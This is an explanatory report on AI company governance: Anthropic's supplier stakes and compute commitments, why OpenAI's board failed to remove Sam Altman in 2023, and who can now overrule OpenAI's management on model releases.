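Anthropic's main suppliers hold Class N shares. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as mainly "strategic business partners". These shares carry the same claim on profits as the Class A shares that the public bought, but they have no vote except where the law requires one. They generally convert to Class A shares, which the new owner can vote, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

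Seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's Class N shares alongside its November 2026 listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* on the Russian trade site Sostav. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

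The table lists the largest ties. The information comes mostly from two accounts of the listing documents, Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $23 billion before the listing and $10 billion alongside it; 13.4% of the stock | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion more, some of which Google can defer if revenue falls short |
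| Amazon | About $18 billion; 14.6% of the stock | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches computing milestones |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus shares alongside the listing | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion agreed in 2025; $10 billion alongside the listing | Sells chips mainly through cloud companies | Holds the lease on a data centre that will serve Anthropic |
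| Broadcom | About $1 billion alongside the listing | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Will lend up to $42 billion towards the rent |
| SpaceX | None disclosed | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

None of these companies has much formal power inside Anthropic. Amazon, for example, has no votes, board seat or board observer, according to NDTV Profit. The agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon's holding after the listing was above 12%.

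The financing contracts give suppliers more influence than their shares do. Google can withhold some of its remaining investment if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, though Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them. Amazon pays its remaining investment in $5 billion installments as Anthropic brings computing capacity into use. A venture investor might also pay in stages, but Amazon's condition rewards Anthropic for using more of what Amazon sells.

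Anthropic can pay Broadcom the rent on its chips with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $10 million of rent this way and left the debt alone for five years, it would owe about $15.6 million at the lower rate and $19 million at the higher one. Anthropic has enough cash that it has little need to borrow this way today. It would need to most after a bad year, when it would also be most likely to breach the contract.

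Suppliers also control access to customers. Cloud companies sold 48% of Anthropic's services by revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They bill the customer, take a fee and pass on the rest. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the fee for 2025 at about 16 cents per dollar. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns that they could favour their own models.

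The SpaceX contract is the clearest case of possible hold-up. SpaceX is a direct rival through xAI and has no disclosed stake in Anthropic. Anthropic expected to be paying it about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) treated the 90-day exit as an advantage for Anthropic, but the public filing shows that SpaceX has the same exit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could leave before the replacement capacity arrives. SpaceX would lose a very large customer by leaving, which is a good reason to expect it to stay, but the threat to leave may be enough to get Anthropic to agree to a higher price.

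As Zinner cautions, these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Some suppliers would also lose a lot by harming it. Amazon's stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price, which is more than Amazon would make from Anthropic's $110 billion commitment even if those sales were pure profit. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to help Anthropic survive and grow, but it is much less clear whether it has any reason to want Anthropic to be cautious.

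### How fixed commitments press for revenue

Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments at the end of 2025. By early November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the second overstates Anthropic's unconditional obligations. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that can be cancelled or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. For instance, Anthropic can cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline.

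The firm part is still large, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue would have to grow slightly to cover these bills alone. Later years look more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

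Fixed costs increase the profit a company loses when sales fall. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and computing costs of 70, for a profit of 30, and holding back a model for further safety work would cut revenue by 20%. If computing costs fell in line with sales, they would drop to 56 and profit would fall by one-fifth, to 24. If the developer had to pay the full 70 regardless, profit would fall by two-thirds, to 10. The spending commitment more than triples the profit lost by holding back the model, even if the supplier makes no demands.

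Meanwhile, the supplier has less at stake in the decision, because it collects the minimum payment whether or not the developer releases the model. So the pressure comes from the developer's own executives, who have to find the money. They had sensible reasons for signing the contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic told investors the supply of computing would be the main limit on AI, and renting at short notice costs much more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

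Pausing the training of a new model may be cheaper than holding back a finished one. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and customers wanted more than it could supply. If customers could use some of the chips freed by a pause in training, revenue might even rise for a few months. The gain would not last if rivals kept improving their models and took those customers.

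Cash also reduces the pressure. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted beforehand. Together these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, so the board could afford a costly delay. But the bills are due to rise for years, and Anthropic warns that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

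### Investors that also compete

Several of the same companies back more than one frontier developer, and most of them build models too.

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Builds its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None disclosed | Yes |
| SoftBank | None disclosed | Yes | Not at the frontier |

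Economists study the first pattern as common ownership, because an investor in two rivals may gain little when one takes business from the other. The second pattern raises a more immediate problem because of what the investor learns about its partner. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model became competitive. One received weekly data on its partner's revenue, and some partners could have their engineers work inside each other's companies.

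A developer that shares this much with a future rival in effect gives up knowledge as well as money for computing. In return it also gets technical help, chips designed around its needs, and discounts that in some cases were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. Both sides may benefit, but the arrangement makes it harder for the developer to keep a technical lead to itself, which matters if it had hoped to use that lead to slow down safely.

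### What competition authorities have found

In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff described the deals largely as they stood that September. In at least one, the developer could not launch a model on its own service before offering it on the cloud company's. At least one cloud company also received advance notice of important decisions. The staff said the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing resources and skilled workers, make it harder for the developers in the deals to switch cloud companies, and give cloud companies sensitive information. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

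Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, took a firmer line in the agency's press release, saying that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the facts but advised readers to skip the discussion of risks or treat it with great scepticism, because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. This criticism seems fair when applied to the predictions, but the contract terms come from the companies' own documents, and Ferguson did not dispute them.

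UK merger law recognises three levels of control, the lowest of which is "material influence", roughly the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA considered Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing and its rights to OpenAI's technology. It decided that Microsoft's influence had not grown into actual control, so there was no merger to review. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that the CMA said it had not ruled out competition concerns.

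Competition authorities found less influence in other cases. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, a French developer, according to the law firm Weil. In 2024 it had reached the same view of Google's influence over Anthropic, and the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft did not have lasting control of OpenAI. Most of these decisions predate the largest computing contracts. Merger review also depends on identifying a moment when control changes hands, and there may be no such moment if a developer becomes more dependent with each new contract.

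### Why the suppliers' hold may be weak

A supplier can exploit a customer's dependence only if the customer has no good alternative. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and rents capacity from several competing clouds. If one supplier raised its price or withheld capacity, Anthropic could move at least some work to the others. Suppliers also compete for AI developers' business. One cloud company said internally that its partnership would help ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips, and Microsoft took on Anthropic as a customer despite its large stake in OpenAI.

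Some suppliers now depend heavily on the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in future revenue under contract at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a report that The Decoder summarised in May 2026. Oracle's shares had fallen 45% after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, partly because investors had little trust that OpenAI would pay. Cutting off the developer would be very costly for such a supplier.

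OpenAI's history supports this view. It began with a single cloud provider, which lost its exclusivity, right of first refusal and exclusive licence as OpenAI grew and found other backers. Spreading work across suppliers helps less when a developer owes a minimum payment. Anthropic saves nothing by moving work away from Google until it has used up its minimum. The analyst Patience also notes that the big cloud companies own most of the capacity, and so keep considerable influence over Anthropic's costs however it divides its orders.

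Suppliers' money has arguably also made the market more competitive. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have paid for frontier models out of early sales, and without these deals Google and a few other giants might have dominated the field. Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to those companies' dominance. But the benefit has gone mostly to developers that secured a deal early. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts. A start-up in that position today would compete for chips with customers who have committed to paying for theirs into the 2030s.

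## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving. OpenAI's investors had no vote on these decisions. The pressure to reinstate him came mainly from superstakeholders, in this case the staff and Microsoft.

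### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. Donations could not pay for the computing OpenAI needed, so in 2019 the directors moved the staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell shares, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the directors seem to have owed a duty only to the nonprofit's mission, and that OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

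The subsidiary also capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, at most 100 times, with the rest going to the nonprofit. A cap like this changes an investor's incentives only when returns get close to it. Someone who invests $10 with a cap of 100 times gains from every extra dollar of profit until they have received $1,000. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

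*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before reaching its profit caps. Microsoft's share was $92 billion, on an investment of about $13 billion, and the nonprofit's was about $6 billion. The caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in under four years. OpenAI was valued at less than $90 billion in 2023, so the caps were too high to make anyone less interested in profit.

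In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever had thought for at least a year that Altman should go. He waited until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025.

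### Five days in November

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

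On Thursday night the four directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired. The board then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours.

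By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Meanwhile, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission.

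On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to match the staff's pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure comes to about $32 million per employee.

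On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who later testified that he was trying to save the company.

The two sides spent Tuesday negotiating over a new board. Altman asked Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible directors, and they rejected some of the candidates. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board made up of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Nadella has denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and Taylor has pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. Even if both are right, Microsoft had a lot of influence over the membership of a board on which it had no vote.

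### Why the staff's threat was believable

Staff had money at stake because the firing put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares, at a valuation of around $80 billion. But employees who want to protect their shares do not normally give them up.

Suppose an employee's shares are worth 100 if Altman returns, 40 if the board holds firm and everyone stays, and nothing if the employee leaves. The employee may sign a letter threatening to leave, but would do better to stay and keep the 40, so a board that understands this can ignore the letter. If Microsoft offers to replace the shares with something worth 90, leaving becomes better than staying, and the board has to take the threat seriously. Luciano-Adams reports that Toner, testifying at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threats and gave Altman more leverage.

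Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also reduced what the board could achieve by holding out. If the staff had moved, they would have continued much the same work at a company that no nonprofit controlled. Even a director who cared only about the mission could therefore have had good reason to give in.

Money was probably not the whole explanation. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had declared their loyalty to Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also signed the letter, although he testified that he was not worried about his own shares.

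### The disputed reasons

The board gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour when it fired him. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and wondered whether jealousy was involved. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he used the phrase "amateur city" to describe how OpenAI handled the firing.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It accepted that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their discretion, but found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as O'Brien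 and Hadero reported. It also criticised the directors for not letting Altman respond before they fired him, according to Gerut (2024) in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*.

At the trial in spring 2026, Toner attributed the removal to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. CTech reports that Sutskever told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe development of advanced AI.

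Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He had a personal interest in the case as a defendant, and so did some witnesses against him, since Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had waited too long to sue, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Elon Musk Loses Case Against Sam Altman Over OpenAI's Overhaul* (2026). It did not decide who was right about the firing.

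The review and the testimony conflict less than they first appear to. The directors thought they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, though they do not seem to have thought that any particular product was dangerous. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's word cannot oversee safety or much else. If Murati's account is right, the incident was a breach of trust about a safety check, and could reasonably be classed as a matter of either trust or safety.

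### What the board lacked

In agency terms, the board was the principal and Altman was the agent, and the board's standard remedy was dismissal. Dismissal works as a threat only if it hurts the agent more than the principal. Altman had an offer from Microsoft within days, while the board faced losing nearly all of OpenAI's employees.

The directors also knew too little. Toner and McCauley learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Altman replied that it was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The nonprofit seems to have had no staff who could keep the board informed, so the directors depended on the company's executives for information about those same executives. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

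The case against Altman therefore depended heavily on Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her claims with the people involved, and knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. He accepted her account of the model and the safety board without knowing whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

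Inexperience only partly explains the failure, because preparing more thoroughly would have risked exposing the plan. If the directors had interviewed a dozen employees and consulted Microsoft, Altman would probably have heard about it and had time to organise a defence. They kept the plan secret to preserve the surprise, which left them without allies. They also misjudged the staff, whom Sutskever had not expected to "feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the board did not foresee that the firing would destabilise the company.

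Better preparation might still not have been enough, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and had approval rights over certain major decisions. These rights did not cover hiring or firing the chief executive, but according to an internal OpenAI memo from 2019, they covered mergers. So even if Anthropic had agreed to a merger, the board probably could not have completed it without Microsoft's consent.

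### The ice-cream precedent

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, call the directors on boards like OpenAI's self-appointed mission guardians, or "agents without principals". Nobody outside the board can replace them, and they have no measure of success as clear as profit is for an ordinary company. Most critics conclude that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little to protect the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also go too far in protecting it, harming investors and the mission at once, a result they call "double trouble". They have found one earlier case, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

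To win its deal to buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the consumer-goods group Unilever agreed to give the company an unusual board. Nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors and be responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations. For two decades the parties kept their disputes mostly private. In 2008, for instance, the directors objected to closing a factory in Vermont, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan.

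The arrangement broke down over Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the 1980s. In 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while continuing to sell in Israel. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had the company announce that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the brand would stay in Israel in some other form, a promise the directors publicly disowned.

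At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement made Zinger, previously a licensee whom the board could drop, the owner of the business.

The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which became independent in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The removed directors were challenging these changes in court in early 2026.

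Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk, Altman remained chief executive, and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom the press described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies.

### How much the two cases can support

Two cases are too few to show how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's had its arrangement for about 21 years before the public fight and OpenAI had its own for about four, which makes two crises in roughly 25 company-years. Ordinary boards also botch dismissals, and Fried and Reiter give no rate for comparison. They acknowledge that they have few cases and that motives are hard to know. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

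The harm to investors is less certain than the phrase "double trouble" suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week, and an article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. OpenAI's investors faced a serious danger, but those who kept their stakes made very large gains, as the company was worth $852 billion by May 2026.

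The harm to the mission is also hard to establish. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors clearly failed to achieve their main aim, though their first lawsuit won some concessions, including a commitment from Unilever to support Palestinian almond growers. At OpenAI, nobody knows how safety would have fared if the board had not fired Altman. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. That may be only part of the truth, but it does not obviously support the claim that Altman's firing drove him out.

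The comparison between OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's is also loose. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli dispute fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and farming. But directors of any company normally care whether the chief executive tells them the truth. If WilmerHale was right about the reasons for the firing, OpenAI's directors may have been doing an ordinary job badly rather than sacrificing profit for safety. Fried and Reiter reply that the damage was the same whatever the motive, and doubt that directors who answered to investors would have let either crisis happen. That seems plausible for OpenAI, since such directors would almost certainly have called Microsoft before firing the chief executive.

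Poor execution could explain much of what happened, but it does not entirely clear the board's structure of blame. When a board picks its own members, nobody outside it can insist on experienced directors, so the inexperience that Sutskever described may have been partly a result of how directors were chosen.

Both boards also tried to use power that they did not really have. Ben & Jerry's directors could block a licence, but Unilever could still transfer the business, and OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but not stop the staff from following him. In both cases investors could not dismiss the guardians, but the guardians depended on people who disagreed with them. This suggests a different remedy from the one Fried and Reiter prefer. They would let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's rules allowed in May 2026, whereas OpenAI's directors might have done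 better with their own investigators, a successor whom the staff respected and computing contracts that did not favour one side in a dispute. Those advantages would have given investors even more reason to fear the board.

The standard view, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops, explains why the board failed better than it explains why the board fired the chief executive. It correctly predicts that staff and suppliers with a claim on profits will defeat a board that threatens those profits. But it also implies that directors will be timid, and these directors risked the whole company. Fried and Reiter's theory explains why they took that risk, but it explains less about why they lost.

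Both views can be true if a board's only strong power is the drastic one of removing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no staff to audit a claim or test a model, so they could either accept what Altman told them or try to remove him. For years they mostly accepted it. Later directors know that the attempt to remove him failed, which gives them good reason to accept what they are told as well.

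## Who can overrule OpenAI's management now?

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can now hold back a single model without having to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. This power should be easier to use than dismissal, because staff who would resign over losing Altman are unlikely to resign over a delay of a few weeks. But most of the committee's members also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to restrain.

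### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the existing for-profit company, which capped investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025.

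On 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation. The first column of figures below comes from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The second adjusts them for the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The adjustment assumes that the whole sum bought new shares and that OpenAI issued no others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, made the same assumptions when it estimated the Foundation's stake.

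| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Estimated stake after March 2026 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23.1% | $197 billion |
| Current and former staff, other investors | 47% | 40.3% | $343 billion |
| Buyers in the March 2026 round | None from this round | 14.3% | $122 billion |

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, Class N, which has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. This control doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so OpenAI can sell ordinary stock without weakening it. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the agreements with the states do not describe this power as "sole", so someone else could have it too.

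Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a lot of money at stake. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A decision that cut the company's value by 1% would now cost the Foundation about $1.9 billion that it could have given away. It also has a warrant that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so its value would have to exceed $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Like a stock option, the warrant adds to the Foundation's gains if the company is enormously successful without adding to its losses if the company fails.

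### What OpenAI promised the two states

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, but only Delaware's voters can replace her. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI made nearly the same promises to Delaware and California. The clause numbers below are from its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the last column draws mostly on Not For Private Gain's review.

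| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | Record by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them while it keeps its Class N shares | In force |
| 3–6 | Both bodies have the same mission, and the Foundation's directors owe duties to that mission and the public | No announced change |
| 7 | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that elect directors | No known breach |
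| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | In the charter; critics doubt that the company follows it |
| 9, 11 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over safety matters and can halt a release | Two formal requests for delay |
| 10 | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but attends its meetings and receives its papers | Zico Kolter is chair |
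| 12 | OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | New protections for teenagers; a lawsuit from Florida |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free | Amount not public |
| 14 | Within a year, one more director serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| 15–16 | Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only employee, but several directors have business ties |
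| 17 | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | First report not yet due |
| 18–20 | OpenAI meets the attorney general regularly, gives 21 days' notice of major changes and pays for expert reviews of them | No known event that required notice |
| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training in their duties | No public confirmation |

Clause 8 changes the directors' duties the most. Suppose a release would earn stockholders 100, benefit users by 20 and cause outsiders an expected harm of 30. Directors of an ordinary PBC could approve it, because the total is +90. If OpenAI's directors treat the release as a safety question, they must leave out the 100, which makes the total −10, so they should refuse.

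Much depends on what counts as a safety question, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. A director could also use the mission to justify considering money, by arguing that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds the most advanced AI before its rivals do, and that doing so requires revenue and therefore the release.

The states' own powers are mostly rights to information. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of the Class N shares. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, but three weeks is enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, but it sets no fine for breaking it.

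An attorney general is also an agent with more than one interest. The first clause of California's memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created there. A Californian official can reasonably want both, but the rest of humanity gains little from them, and an official who values them may hesitate to threaten the company.

### How OpenAI decides to release a model

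OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs releases that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. The group reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do.

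The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can decide without them. The group can therefore only advise management. Restraining management is the job of the Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions, and of the board, which can reverse them.

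When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board. The board expanded the committee's authority that September. Under the 2025 agreements, the committee can halt a release even if the model passes all of OpenAI's own thresholds. Kolter, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that its work extends beyond catastrophes to the whole range of safety issues in widely used AI (Fortune, 2025).

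It is unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval for each release or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters if the committee is busy or badly informed, because its silence would block a release only if approval is required. The framework seems to let OpenAI go ahead unless the committee objects, whereas California's memorandum refers to an "effective approval right", which suggests that approval is required. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company that OpenAI has not published.

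The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much of the process outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on Astra and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and began revising its framework. The large run resumed on 28 August.

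OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the first model it had rated Critical. Selected organisations got access first, and OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The US government had reviewed the model under a voluntary arrangement that gave it no power to block the release, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains.

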